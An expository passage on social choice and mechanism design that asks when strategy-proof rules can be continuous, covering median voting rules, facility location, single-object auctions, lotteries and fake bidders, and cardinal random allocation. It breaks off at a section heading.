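Suppose there is only one person, and the rule can choose only the points 0 and 1 on a line. A strategy-proof rule must choose 0 for every report below 0.5 and 1 for every report above 0.5, so it jumps at 0.5 whichever point it selects there. If 0.4 and 0.6 are also options, the rule has three smaller jumps, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

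On a line, a gap in a person's option set would make the outcome jump when their ideal location crossed the gap's midpoint, so under a continuous strategy-proof rule each person's option set is an interval. People whose ideal location is in their interval get that location, and everyone else gets the nearer end.

In the plane, a person's choice from an option set can jump even if the set is in one piece. If the options are the points on the shore of a round lake, the centre is equally far from all of them. Moving the person's ideal from slightly north of the centre to slightly south of it moves their choice from the northern shore to the southern shore.

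Jia shows why this happens whenever some ideal point has two nearest options, c and d. If the report moves slightly from that point towards c, then c becomes the only nearest option and the rule must select it. If it moves slightly towards d, the rule must select d. Reports arbitrarily close together therefore lead to different outcomes. Under a continuous rule, every point must have exactly one nearest option, and a theorem by Bunt and Motzkin implies that the option set is then convex. Conversely, when the option set is closed and convex, the option nearest to the report never moves farther than the report does. So a strategy-proof rule is continuous exactly when every person's option set is convex, whatever the others report.

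### Medians with phantom reports

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described the strategy-proof rules on a line for people with single-peaked preferences, assuming that the rules use only their ideal points. If such a rule is anonymous, it selects the median of the reported ideal points and some fixed numbers called phantom voters. With n people there are n + 1 phantoms, so the total is odd and the median is always a single number.

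Suppose the phantoms for the three housemates are at 19, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. If the housemates report 18, 20 and 23, the median of the seven numbers is 21, so the thermostat is set to 21, which is nobody's ideal. Ben, who wants 20, cannot lower the setting, because his option set is the interval from 21 to 22. Chloe, who wants 23, can only move it between 20 and 21. Both already get the option closest to their ideal.

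The phantoms are the outcomes at the extreme profiles, where every housemate asks for either the coldest or the hottest temperature on the dial. The setting is 19 if all three ask for the coldest, 21 if one asks for the hottest instead, 22 if two do, and 24 if all three do. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that the outcomes at these profiles determine a continuous strategy-proof rule on a line.

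The example shows how their argument works. Ana and Ben want less than 21 degrees, so 21 is the lower end of their option sets, and they can move their reports to the coldest temperature without changing the setting. Chloe wants more than 21, so she can move hers to the hottest. The setting at (18, 20, 23) must therefore equal the setting when one person asks for the hottest temperature and two ask for the coldest. The argument needs an extra step for a person whose ideal equals the outcome. It relies on continuity to guarantee that option sets are intervals. If Ana's option set had a gap, moving her report away from the outcome could make the outcome jump.

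With these phantoms the rule isn't unanimous, because the housemates get 19 degrees even if all three want 17. If the lowest phantom moves to the bottom of the dial and the highest to the top, they cancel each other out. The rule is then efficient, and only n − 1 phantoms are left to choose. For three people, putting one of the two remaining phantoms at each end of the dial gives the ordinary median, and putting both at the top gives the highest report.

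Rules that are not anonymous need a fixed number for each group of people, instead of for each group size. The outcome is the highest level t such that some group has a number of at least t and all its members ask for at least t. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, give the example of the consortium of oil companies that set Iran's annual output from 1954. Each company had a fixed share, and output was the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares supported. Suppose companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% voted for 5, 4, 3 and 6 units. The output would be 4 units, because 80% supported at least that much and only 50% supported more.

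### Unanimity instead of continuity

Border and Jordan consider people who care only about how far the outcome is from their ideal point on a line. Without assuming continuity, they prove that every unanimous strategy-proof rule is uncompromising. This means that if the outcome is below Chloe's ideal, it stays the same as long as she reports an ideal above it, and likewise in the other direction. They then prove that uncompromising rules are continuous.

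With two people, a short argument shows why unanimity excludes jumps. Suppose that when Ben reports 20 degrees, Ana can bring about 18 or 23 but nothing in between. If she reports 20.6, the setting is 23. Ben then raises his report to 20.6 as well. Since 23 was a nearest option for him when he reported 20, his other options are all at least three degrees from 20. So 23 is still his nearest option, and the setting stays there even though both people now report 20.6, which violates unanimity. If Ben had reported more than 20.5, the same argument would work with Ana reporting 20.4 and getting 18. For larger groups, Border and Jordan give a longer argument that changes the reports one at a time.

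They also characterise uncompromising rules by a continuity condition. They call a point a phantom if the rule selects it at some profile where it is nobody's ideal. A rule for n people is uncompromising exactly when it has at most 2ⁿ phantoms and, for each person or phantom, the profiles at which the rule selects that person's ideal or that phantom form a closed set. For example, if the rule selects Ben's ideal at every profile in a converging sequence, it must also select his ideal at the limit.

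The average fails the first part of the condition because it selects infinitely many points that are nobody's ideal. The rule "23 degrees if anyone's ideal exceeds 20.5, otherwise 18" has only two phantoms but fails the second part. As the highest report falls towards 20.5, the setting stays at 23, then jumps to 18 when the report reaches 20.5. This rule, a version of an example by Border and Jordan, is strategy-proof for people who care only about distance from their ideal. It can be both strategy-proof and discontinuous because it is not unanimous.

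The proof of the characterisation relies on connectedness. Suppose the outcome is below Chloe's ideal. The reports she could make above the outcome form an interval. Under the closed-set condition, the reports that leave the outcome unchanged and the reports that change it form disjoint closed sets. Because an interval is connected, one of these sets must be empty. Her current report leaves the outcome unchanged, so every other report in the interval does too.

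Differentiability is a much stronger requirement than continuity. Suppose Chloe's report increases while the other reports stay fixed. Under an uncompromising rule, the outcome passes through up to three stretches, in which it is constant, then equals her report, then is constant again. The rule has a kink wherever two stretches meet. A differentiable rule has no kinks, so for any fixed reports by the others, the outcome either always equals Chloe's report or doesn't depend on it.

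Two people cannot both completely determine the outcome. Suppose they could, and that Ana's ideal is 18 and Ben's is 20. If Ana moves to 17 first, the outcome is 17, and Ben cannot change it by moving up to 21 because it is already below his ideal. If Ben moves to 21 first, the outcome is 21, and Ana cannot change it by moving down to 17. Both orders end with the same reports but different outcomes, which is impossible. Border and Jordan conclude that every differentiable uncompromising rule is constant or dictatorial. They therefore avoided assuming smoothness, which Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein had assumed in a related impossibility theorem.

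### People who prefer too warm to too cold

With asymmetric single-peaked preferences, two people with the same ideal may rank the other settings differently. Suppose a rule uses only people's ideals, can select only 18 or 23 degrees, and switches between them at 20.5. If Ben's ideal is 20 but he prefers 23 to 18, he gets 18 and can gain by reporting 21. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) give a similar example and note that the range of a rule in Moulin's theorem (the set of outcomes it selects at some profile) is always an interval. If a rule uses only ideals and preferences may be asymmetric, strategy-proofness alone therefore rules out gaps in the range.

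A rule that also takes into account how people compare 18 with 23 can have a gap, for example by letting the majority decide between the two settings. Massó and Moreno de Barreda describe such a rule and point out that it is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences. But it is discontinuous, because if Ben's vote is decisive and his preference shifts gradually from favouring 18 to favouring 23, the setting must jump at some point.

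Continuity can replace the assumption that a rule uses only people's ideals. *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"* (Ching, 1998) proves that a rule for continuous single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof and continuous exactly when it is one of Moulin's medians, including those that are not anonymous. Continuity rules out gaps in a person's option set, so the set is an interval. The person's best point in an interval depends only on their ideal, however asymmetric the rest of their preference is, so the rule uses only ideals.

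Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, note that Yves Sprumont derived the same rules in a third way, by assuming that the range is convex, meaning it has no gaps. They add a fourth, based on non-bossiness. Every rule satisfies the usual version of that condition here, since everyone gets the same thermostat setting. Their version requires that nobody can change the outcome by a misreport that leaves them just as well off. They prove that, when preferences are single-peaked, a strategy-proof rule satisfies this condition exactly when its range is convex. If the range has a gap, so that the only settings are 18 and 23, someone who is indifferent between them may be able to move everyone else by five degrees without becoming worse off.

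Ching's result does not extend to every similar problem. *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (Protopapas, 2018) studies rules that select an interval, such as the range in which a thermostat lets the temperature drift. Strategy-proof rules of this kind that depend only on people's ideals are again generalised medians. Continuity can replace dependence on ideals alone only if one also requires voter sovereignty, which roughly means that people can bring about any outcome through their reports.

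### Two dimensions

In the plane, the natural counterpart of the median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want a fire station at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5), measured in kilometres east and north of the town hall. The median of each coordinate is 1, so the station goes to (1, 1). By changing his report, Ben can move the station to any point from 0 to 1 kilometre east and 0 to 5 kilometres north, and (1, 1) is the point in this rectangle nearest to his ideal. Everyone's option set under this rule is a rectangle, which is convex, so the rule is both strategy-proof and continuous.

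Border and Jordan study a version in which two people with the same ideal location may weigh east-west and north-south distances differently. They prove that every unanimous strategy-proof rule treats the two coordinates separately and applies an uncompromising rule to each, which makes the whole rule continuous. But if people's preferred position in one direction may depend even slightly on the position in the other, only dictatorial rules are unanimous and strategy-proof.

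If everyone cares only about ordinary distance, nothing in their preferences makes north and east special. The rule can equally well take medians along north-east and south-east axes. In the example, this moves the station from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5), and the rule is still strategy-proof. A characterisation of these rules must therefore identify the axes as well as the medians.

K. H. Kim and F. W. Roush showed in 1984 that the anonymous, continuous and strategy-proof rules in the plane are medians along perpendicular axes, possibly with phantoms. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1993), in *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes*, showed that a strategy-proof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when its range is convex. A unanimous rule selects any point on which everyone agrees, so its range is the whole plane, which is convex. Kim and Roush's description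 therefore holds for unanimous rules even if continuity is not assumed.

### Why a convex range is enough

In September 2026 Jia extended this equivalence to any finite number of dimensions. A strategy-proof rule for people who care only about distance is continuous if and only if its range is convex, so every unanimous strategy-proof rule is continuous. The earlier bounds on how far the outcome of a continuous strategy-proof rule can move when the reports change therefore apply to every unanimous strategy-proof rule.

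The range matters because a group that reports a common point behaves like a single person. Suppose the rule selects y at some profile. If Ana changes her report to y, the outcome must stay at y, since otherwise she could get y when it is her ideal by giving her original report instead. The outcome also stays at y when Ben and then Chloe switch to y, so the rule selects y when everyone reports y. By similar reasoning, when everyone reports the same point, the rule selects a nearest point of its range. If the rule is continuous, the earlier argument about one person's options implies that the range is convex.

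This direction already excludes many continuous rules. If a town lies around a bay and the fire station may go anywhere on land, the possible sites form a horseshoe. Every strategy-proof rule that uses all these sites must jump somewhere, for instance when all the residents' reports move together across the middle of the bay.

The other direction is harder, because a convex range does not obviously imply that each person's option set is convex. Even if the rule can select every point in the plane, the points that Ana can bring about, given the others' reports, might have a gap. On a line, the argument with 20.6 degrees rules out such a gap for two people. In higher dimensions, a report can approach an outcome from many directions, so Jia uses calculus instead.

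The main idea can be described for two people on a line. Ana's sensitivity is the distance the outcome moves per unit of change in her report, and Ben's is defined in the same way. The proof combines three facts:

- Under a strategy-proof rule, neither sensitivity is ever negative, because the outcome never moves in the opposite direction to a report.
- Ana's sensitivity stays the same if Ben's report moves straight towards hers.
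- When the two reports coincide and move together, the outcome is the nearest point of a convex range, so it moves at most as far as they do. The two sensitivities therefore add up to at most one.

The second fact lets us move Ben's report arbitrarily close to Ana's without changing her sensitivity. The other two then imply that her sensitivity is at most one. A jump would mean infinite sensitivity, so there are no jumps. Jia makes this argument in any number of dimensions, using a generalised derivative that exists even for functions that might jump.

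For larger groups, we repeat the same argument. With three people, we first treat Ana and Ben as one person who makes a common report, and Chloe as the other. Since the range is convex, the two-person result shows that the set of points Ana and Ben can bring about together, given Chloe's report, is also convex. This set is the range of the two-person rule we get by fixing Chloe's report, so the same result shows that Ana's own option set is convex.

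Researchers on facility location compare the total distance from the chosen site to everyone's ideal points with the smallest possible total, and look for rules whose worst-case ratio is low. If everyone wants the same site, the smallest total is zero, so a rule that selects another site has an infinite ratio. Every strategy-proof rule with a finite ratio is therefore unanimous, and hence continuous. Jia uses this to prove that, with at least three people, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest worst-case ratio of all anonymous strategy-proof rules. That ratio is at most about 1.55 in any number of dimensions.

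Jia also identifies the anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules that meet two further conditions. First, if all the reports shift by the same amount, the outcome must shift with them. Second, no one can move the outcome arbitrarily far while the others' reports stay fixed. The only such rules use one set of perpendicular axes and select a fixed rank in each coordinate, such as the second-lowest of five reports. The rank cannot be the lowest or the highest, so with three people it must be the median.

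Median rules with phantoms generally violate the condition that shifting every report by the same amount shifts the outcome by that amount. For example, with five people and two phantoms at zero, reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an outcome of 2. If every report falls by 3, the outcome falls to 0, not to −1.

### Budgets and gaps

Brandt and colleagues study how to divide a budget between two projects. Each person reports an ideal share for the second project, from 0 to 1, and the rules they consider use only these reports. They allow any collection of single-peaked preferences that includes at least one preference for each ideal share. For every such collection, they prove that the continuous, anonymous and strategy-proof rules are exactly the medians of the n reported shares and n + 1 phantoms.

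They call continuity essential for this characterisation and give an example of a discontinuous strategy-proof rule for one person: f(p) = 0 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 1 if p ≥ 0.5. This is the rule described at the start, with options 0 and 1 and ties going to 1. It is strategy-proof if the person cares only about distance, but no median with fixed phantoms gives the same outcomes.

The example does not contradict Jia's theorem, because the rule is not unanimous. Someone who wants to give 30% to the second project gets 0%, even though no one else affects the outcome. The rule's range is {0, 1}, which is not convex.

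If people care only about distance, unanimity could replace continuity, but it would also exclude some continuous rules, such as one that always sets the share at 50%. Requiring a convex range instead would allow exactly the same strategy-proof rules as continuity does. Jia's theorem covers only ordinary distance, so neither substitution follows from it when the collection includes asymmetric preferences. Brandt and colleagues therefore gain generality by assuming continuity directly.

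Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that when preferences are symmetric, every strategy-proof rule on an interval is a generalised median, possibly with gaps that the outcome jumps over. Continuity excludes the rules with gaps. Suppose a fire station can go anywhere on a ten-kilometre road except in a marsh between kilometres 4 and 6. The rule takes the median of the reports and, if it falls in the marsh, moves the station to the nearer edge. Reports of 3, 4.9 and 8 put the station at 4, and reports of 3, 5.1 and 8 put it at 6.

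The jump must come at the midpoint of the gap, which is 5. If it came at 4.5, someone at 4.8 with the median report would get a station at 6 and could move it to 4 by reporting 4.4. No phantom may lie inside a gap. If the median is exactly 5, the rule may choose either edge, and the choice may depend on the other reports, as long as moving a report right never moves the station left. Massó and Moreno de Barreda consider such jumps necessary when some sites are infeasible, and people who delegate a decision sometimes create gaps on purpose.

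Rules with gaps can also satisfy a fairness condition called proportionality. A budget rule is proportional if, whenever each person wants to spend the whole budget on a single project, each project's share equals the fraction of people who want it. Brandt and colleagues prove that for two projects only one continuous strategy-proof rule is proportional. Its phantoms are evenly spaced, at 0, 0.5 and 1 for two people.

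Without continuity, the median with evenly spaced phantoms is not the only proportional and strategy-proof rule if people care only about distance. For example, a rule for two people can take the same median but skip the shares between 0.6 and 0.9, moving to the nearer end. It is still proportional, because the outcomes at the extreme profiles are 0, 0.5 and 1, and it is strategy-proof because no phantom lies in the gap. But if both people want a share of 0.7, they get 0.6. Unanimity would rule out this gap, but proportionality does not, because it restricts the rule only when everyone takes an extreme position. If the rule must work for all single-peaked preferences, such gaps are impossible, and Brandt and colleagues cite a recent proof by Jennings and others that only the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is then both strategy-proof and proportional.

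## Can a rule that awards one indivisible object be continuous?

A rule that awards a painting to one bidder must switch the winner abruptly at some point, unless it ignores the bids, because each bidder either wins or loses. A strategy-proof location rule can avoid such jumps by giving everyone an option set without gaps. With a painting, suitable payments can make the switch harmless to the bidders, and a lottery can replace it with a gradual change in each bidder's chance of winning.

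### Why the winner must jump

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each submit a bid stating what a painting is worth to them, which can be any amount from zero upwards. We can move in a straight line from any profile of bids to any other, so the domain is connected. There are only four outcomes: one of the three wins, or the seller keeps the painting. A continuous rule must therefore choose the same outcome at every profile, so every auction whose winner depends on the bids is discontinuous.

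Including payments in the outcome does not remove the discontinuity. The payments can vary smoothly, but no continuous path leads from an outcome in which Ana has the painting to one in which Ben has it. Payments can, however, determine how much the jump matters to Ana and Ben.

### Thresholds

A mechanism here specifies the winner and everyone's payment. If it is strategy-proof, Ana's bid can affect her payment only by determining whether she wins. If two winning bids led to different payments, she would submit the cheaper one whatever the painting was worth to her. The same is true of two losing bids.

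The others' bids therefore determine two numbers for Ana. One is an amount, often zero, that she receives or pays whether or not she wins. The other is a threshold, the extra amount she pays if she wins. She must win if her value is above the threshold and lose if it is below. Basu and Mukherjee start from this well-known description of strategy-proof mechanisms.

Leaving aside the fixed amount, Ana gains her value minus the threshold if she wins and nothing if she loses. When her value rises past the threshold, she gets the painting, but her gain rises continuously from zero. So under a strategy-proof mechanism, her welfare never jumps when her own value changes. It can jump only if a change in someone else's bid makes her threshold or her fixed amount jump.

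In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid, so that bid is each person's threshold. If every bid changes by at most one euro, each threshold also changes by at most one euro, each person's gain by at most two, and the seller's revenue by at most one. The winner of the painting can still change abruptly at a tie, but everyone's welfare changes continuously.

### A threshold that jumps

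Basu and Mukherjee give an example of a strategy-proof mechanism without this property. If Ben bids less than 50, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If he bids 50 or more, Ana wins only if she bids at least twice as much, and she then pays twice his bid.

Suppose the painting is worth 75 to Ana. If Ben bids 49.9, she wins, pays 49.9 and gains 25.1. If he bids 50, her threshold jumps to 100, so Ben wins and pays 50, the lowest bid that would have won. If the painting is worth exactly 50 to him, he gains nothing by winning, so Ana could profitably pay him to bid 49.9.

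The example violates Basu and Mukherjee's continuity condition, which requires bidders to be indifferent wherever they switch between winning and losing. If Ben's bids rise towards 50, Ana wins at every profile in the sequence but loses at the limit, and she is far from indifferent between the two outcomes. The same argument works for any jump in a threshold, because some value lies between the threshold's old and new levels. Basu and Mukherjee use this argument to prove that, under their other conditions, continuity makes every threshold a continuous function of the others' bids.

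### Basu and Mukherjee's theorem

Their theorem is about mechanisms for three or more people that always award the object. Besides strategy-proofness and continuity, it has three conditions:

- **Weak agent sovereignty:** whatever the others bid, each person has some bid that wins.
- **Non-bossiness in decisions:** the rule is non-bossy about who gets the object, though not necessarily about payments.
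- **A boundary condition:** someone who bids zero does not win if anyone else bids more than zero.

Basu and Mukherjee claim that exactly the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms meet all these requirements. In a VCG mechanism for one object, a person with the highest value wins and pays the highest rival value. Each person may also receive or pay an amount that depends only on the others' bids. The second-price auction is the VCG mechanism in which these extra amounts are zero. The claim is striking because it implies that the object always goes to whoever values it most, even though none of the requirements mentions efficiency.

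The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the seller counts Ana's bid double, awards the painting to the person with the highest score, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would have won. If Ana bids 6, Ben 10 and Chloe 0, the scores are 12, 10 and 0. Ana wins and pays 5, although the painting is worth more to Ben.

This mechanism satisfies every condition. Ana's threshold is half the highest rival bid, and Ben's is the higher of Chloe's bid and twice Ana's. Both vary continuously, and so does Chloe's. Anyone can win by bidding enough, and a bid of zero never beats a positive one. If the seller breaks ties in a fixed order, a loser who changes their bid and still loses doesn't change who wins.

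The mistake is in a lemma stating that if all but one person bid the same amount and the remaining person bids exactly their threshold, then everyone is exactly at their own threshold. But if Ana and Chloe both bid 10, Ben's threshold is 20, and when he bids 20, Chloe's threshold is also 20, so her bid of 10 is below it.

Continuity therefore rules out a mechanism that starts to favour Ben when his bid reaches 50, but not one that favours Ana by the same factor at every profile. It also does not restrict the extra amounts in a VCG mechanism. For example, the seller could give Chloe 1,000 euros whenever Ana bids more than 50. Chloe's welfare then jumps when Ana's bid passes 50, but the condition still holds because it only compares winning with losing at a single profile. Full welfare continuity would exclude this mechanism.

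### What continuity leaves open

Mishra and Quadir characterise a class of rules that includes the one with Ana's doubled bid. Under a mild continuity condition of their own, they show that payments can make a non-bossy rule strategy-proof exactly when the rule converts each person's bid into a score and awards the object to the person with the highest score. If no score is at least zero, the seller keeps the object. The conversion may differ between people, but a higher bid must never lower the score, and the rule must break ties in a consistent order.

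A seller may have good reason to treat bidders differently, as Roger Myerson's revenue-maximising auction of 1981 does. Suppose Ana's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Ben's anything from 0 to 200. Each person's score is twice their bid minus their highest possible value. If Ana bids 80 and Ben 120, the scores are 60 and 40, so Ana wins. She pays 70, the bid at which her score would equal Ben's. This threshold varies continuously with Ben's bid, so neither person's welfare jumps.

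Mukherjee (2020), in *On group strategyproof and optimal object allocation*, combines the same notion of continuity with strategy-proofness and a version of agent sovereignty. With two bidders, each person's threshold depends on the other's bid. Ana wins when her bid exceeds her threshold, and this must happen exactly when Ben's bid is below his. The two threshold functions are therefore inverses of each other, and both increase continuously from zero. Any such pair is possible. For example, Ana's threshold may be the square of Ben's bid, and his the square root of hers. If he bids 3, she must bid more than 9 to win, so a bid of 8 loses.

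Efficiency follows if we add anonymity in welfare, meaning that when people swap values, they also swap how well off they are. Basu and Mukherjee (2022) assume this condition in *Strategyproof multidimensional mechanism design without unit demand* and conclude that a continuous mechanism that always sells several objects must give each to its highest bidder. For a single painting, however, anonymity makes continuity unnecessary. Mishra and Quadir report a 2013 result by Mukherjee that any strategy-proof mechanism satisfying anonymity in welfare and always awarding the object gives it to a person who values it most.

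Continuity does not prevent collusion either. In a second-price auction, if Ana bids 100 and Ben 90, he can lower his bid to 50 and save her 40 without losing anything. Mukherjee proves that under every mechanism in the two-person class, the pair can sometimes misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose. Bribing Ben may be just as tempting under a continuous mechanism as under one whose thresholds jump, although a small change in his bid gives Ana only a small gain when the mechanism is continuous.

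Another drawback of these two-person mechanisms is that their payments cannot always add up to zero. If Ana owns the painting and wants to sell it to Ben without an outsider adding or taking money, they can use a posted price of 50 and trade only if her value is at most 50 and his is at least 50. But this rule violates both sovereignty and continuity. If the painting is worth 75 to Ben, his gain drops from 25 to zero as soon as her value rises past 50.

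### A lottery with continuous chances

The other way to avoid a jump is to treat the probabilities of winning as the outcome. Suppose Ana bids v1, Ben bids v2, and Ana wins with probability v1/(v1 + v2). This probability varies continuously as long as the bids are positive. The rule cannot be continuous when both bids are zero, and neither can any other scale-invariant rule that responds to the bids.

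If the winner simply paid nothing, everyone would exaggerate. Myerson showed that payments can make any such rule truthful if a higher bid never reduces a person's chance of winning. In the form given by Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, someone who bids v pays an expected amount of

v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz,

where x(z) is the person's chance of winning with a bid of z, given the others' bids. The first term is the expected value of the painting to someone with value v, and the integral is the part of it that they keep.

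Suppose the painting is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben. She wins with probability 3/4, so the first term is 9/4. With x(z) = z/(z + 1), the integral is 3 − ln 4, or about 1.61. Her expected payment is therefore about 0.64. The seller could collect this by charging her about 0.85 if she wins and nothing if she loses.

The formula works because Ana pays for each small increase in her chance at a rate equal to the bid that secures it. Raising her bid from 2 to 3 increases her chance from 2/3 to 3/4 and costs about 0.20, or 2.45 per unit of probability. This is less than the 3 that a unit of probability is worth to her. Raising it from 3 to 4 would increase her chance by another 1/20 but cost about 3.46 per unit, so she does best by bidding 3.

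The lottery is continuous, but the painting's expected value to whoever gets it is 2.5, compared with 3 in a second-price auction. In the auction, Ana would win for certain and gain 2, instead of an expected 1.61 in the lottery. The seller would receive 1, compared with about 0.75 from both bidders in the lottery. Ben does better in the lottery, with an expected gain of 0.14 instead of nothing.

If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the winner's expected value is (4 ln 2 − 1)/3, or about 0.591, in the lottery and 2/3, or about 0.667, when the highest bidder always wins. A coin toss would give 0.5, so the lottery achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

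### Steeper lotteries

We can reduce the loss by raising both bids to a power k before computing the probabilities, so that Ana wins with probability v1ᵏ/(v1ᵏ + v2ᵏ). The table gives the winner's expected value when values are uniform on [0, 1], and the higher bidder's chance of winning when the bids are 101 and 100.

| Rule | Expected value to the winner | Higher bidder's chance at 101 and 100 |
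|---|---|---|
| Lottery, k = 1 | 0.5909 | 50.2% |
| Lottery, k = 2 | 0.6259 | 50.5% |
| Lottery, k = 10 | 0.6626 | 52.5% |
| Lottery, k = 100 | 0.6666 | 73.0% |
| Highest bidder wins | 0.6667 | 100% |

As k increases, the lottery becomes nearly efficient, but small differences in the bids have a larger effect on the chances. When k is 1,000, a bid of 101 almost certainly beats a bid of 100. No continuous lottery can be fully efficient, because the higher bidder would have to win with certainty however close the bids were, and each person's chance would then jump between zero and one at a tie.

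Online advertising gives a reason to accept some loss of efficiency. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) requires value stability, which means that users whom advertisers value similarly must have similar chances of seeing each advertisement. If the highest bidder always won, one user might see a job advertisement while a nearly identical user saw something else. This is an argument for continuity of the outcome itself, because the condition protects users rather than bidders, whom payments could compensate.

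The loss can be much larger when there are many bidders. Suppose one advertiser values a slot at 100 and a hundred others value it at 10 each. In the proportional lottery, the first advertiser wins with probability 100/1,100, and the winner's expected value is only about 18. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) compares this method with inverse proportional allocation, whose welfare guarantee does not weaken as the number of bidders grows. However, inverse proportional allocation satisfies a weaker form of stability, which limits the change in each advertiser's chance of winning but not the sum of all the changes.

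### Fake bidders

Lotteries have another weakness if people can bid under several names. Suppose Ana, whose value is 3, also enters the lottery under a false name with a bid of 1. Ben bids 1, so her chance of winning under one name or the other rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Her expected gain, after subtracting the payments for both names, rises from about 1.61 to 1.67. In a second-price auction, a false bid could never help her because it could only raise the price she pays.

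Pan and colleagues prove that the second-price auction with symmetric tie-breaking is the only truthful mechanism that treats bidders symmetrically, always awards the object, and prevents bidders from gaining by using false names.

The proof first considers Ana bidding against many rivals who all bid the same lower amount. If she adds a false bidder who copies them, it gets an equal share of whatever probability she does not already have. With n rivals, including the copy, that share is 1/n. For the false bidder not to benefit her, her expected gain must fall, whenever another rival joins, by at least as much as the false bidder would bring her. If her chance of winning stayed a fixed distance below one, these falls would add up in proportion to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. But her gain can never exceed what the painting is worth to her, so her chance of winning must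 come arbitrarily close to one as rivals join. Pan and colleagues then show that the highest bidder must always win, even when there are only two bidders.

A seller who wants immunity to false names as well as these other properties therefore has to accept that the winner changes abruptly at a tie. Pan and colleagues find that more rules qualify if a false name only has to be unprofitable on average, given what bidders expect of each other. One of their examples uses a lottery when there are few bidders and an auction when there are many.

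### Do auctions with jumps have equilibria?

Jumps also make auctions harder to analyse when bidders have no reason to report their true values. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Suppose the painting is worth 100 to Ana, Ben bids 80, and Ben wins ties. Ana gains nothing if she bids 80, but almost 20 if she bids slightly more. Whatever she bids above 80, she would do better with a lower bid that is still above 80, so she has no best reply.

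The usual proofs that a game has a Nash equilibrium show that a fixed point exists, meaning a combination of strategies in which everyone's strategy is a best reply to the others'. They assume that payoffs vary continuously with players' actions. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2014), in *On Existence of Equilibria in Bayesian Allocation Mechanisms*, point out that these proofs don't apply directly to auctions because an auction's outcome function is discontinuous.

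Barelli and colleagues describe several earlier ways around this problem. One is to look only for equilibria in which bidders who value the object more also bid more, but this requires assumptions about how bidders' information is related that rarely hold exactly. Another, from a 2002 paper by Matthew Jackson and others, lets the outcome of a tie depend on the bidders' private information. An equilibrium then exists, but Barelli and colleagues consider such tie-breaking impractical.

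Their own approach relies on the jumps occurring only at ties, which make up a small part of the possible combinations of bids. They approximate the auction by simpler games that have equilibria, for example by allowing only finitely many bids. These equilibria have a limit as the approximation improves. If bidders tied with positive probability in the limit, at least one of them would prefer to bid slightly more or less, which is a contradiction. Ties therefore have probability zero in the limit, and the limit is an equilibrium however the auctioneer would break them.

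This works for first-price and second-price auctions in which people know their own values and those values vary continuously. It also works for all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays their bid whether or not they win. When several people tie for the highest bid in an all-pay auction, they cannot all be certain to win, but each could guarantee a win by bidding slightly more.

The argument can fail when three people bid for something that is worth the same to all of them but whose value they do not know. Barelli and colleagues give an example in which a tie between two people suggests a high value and a tie between all three suggests a low one. Counting each possible tie once, the object is worth 12 more than the bid if Ana ties with only Ben or only Chloe, and 30 less if all three tie. If Ana keeps her bid, she gets half of each 12 and bears a third of the loss of 30, for a total gain of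 2. If she bids slightly more, she wins in every case and loses 6 in total. If she bids slightly less, she gets nothing. She therefore prefers to keep her bid, and so do the others. Barelli and colleagues suggest telling tied bidders how many people tied, charging them a small fee and letting them bid again.

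## Does continuity stop a rule from using strength of preference?

An auction can respond to how much each bidder wants a painting because payments make exaggeration costly. Rules for assigning school places or kidneys usually cannot use payments. A cardinal rule, which uses people's utility numbers, might still respond to strength of preference, unlike an ordinal rule, which uses only their rankings. Continuity alone does not prevent this. But a strategy-proof rule must depend only on the rankings if it is also uniformly continuous over all the utilities that express the same ranking.

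### What rankings leave out

Without lotteries, any strategy-proof rule is ordinal, at least if people are never indifferent. If two reports with the same ranking led to different alternatives, a person with that ranking would always submit the report that led to the alternative she ranks higher, even if the other report were true. Strategy-proof rules that choose lotteries over only two alternatives are also ordinal, because a person always wants the highest available chance of the alternative she prefers.

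With three alternatives, a ranking no longer always determines which lottery is better. Suppose Ana ranks a above b above c. With utilities (1, 0.8, 0) she prefers b for certain to a fair coin toss between a and c, and with (1, 0.2, 0) she prefers the coin toss. Given her ranking, her preferences between lotteries depend on θ, the position of b's utility on a scale from 0 at c's to 1 at a's.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must each get one of three objects, and all of them rank a above b above c. Ana's θ is 0.8, and Ben's and Chloe's are 0.2. An ordinal rule receives three identical reports. If it treats the three people alike, each gets each object with probability 1/3, which is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.4 to the others. If Ana gets b for certain and the other two toss a coin for a, these values rise to 0.8 and 0.5.

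In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market that produces such improvements. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money and buys chances of receiving the objects, at prices that balance supply and demand. If each budget is 1 and the prices are 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, Ana buys b, while Ben and Chloe each buy a 50% chance of a and a 50% chance of c.

Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, note that this procedure is efficient but does not guarantee truthful reports unless there are enough people. Suppose Ana reports a θ of 0.4. If c is still free, the only prices that now balance the market are 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b. She gets a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4, which is worth 0.85 to her instead of 0.8. (These prices would also balance the market if she told the truth, but so would the first ones, and her lie rules those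 out.)

### Strategy-proofness and the scale of utilities

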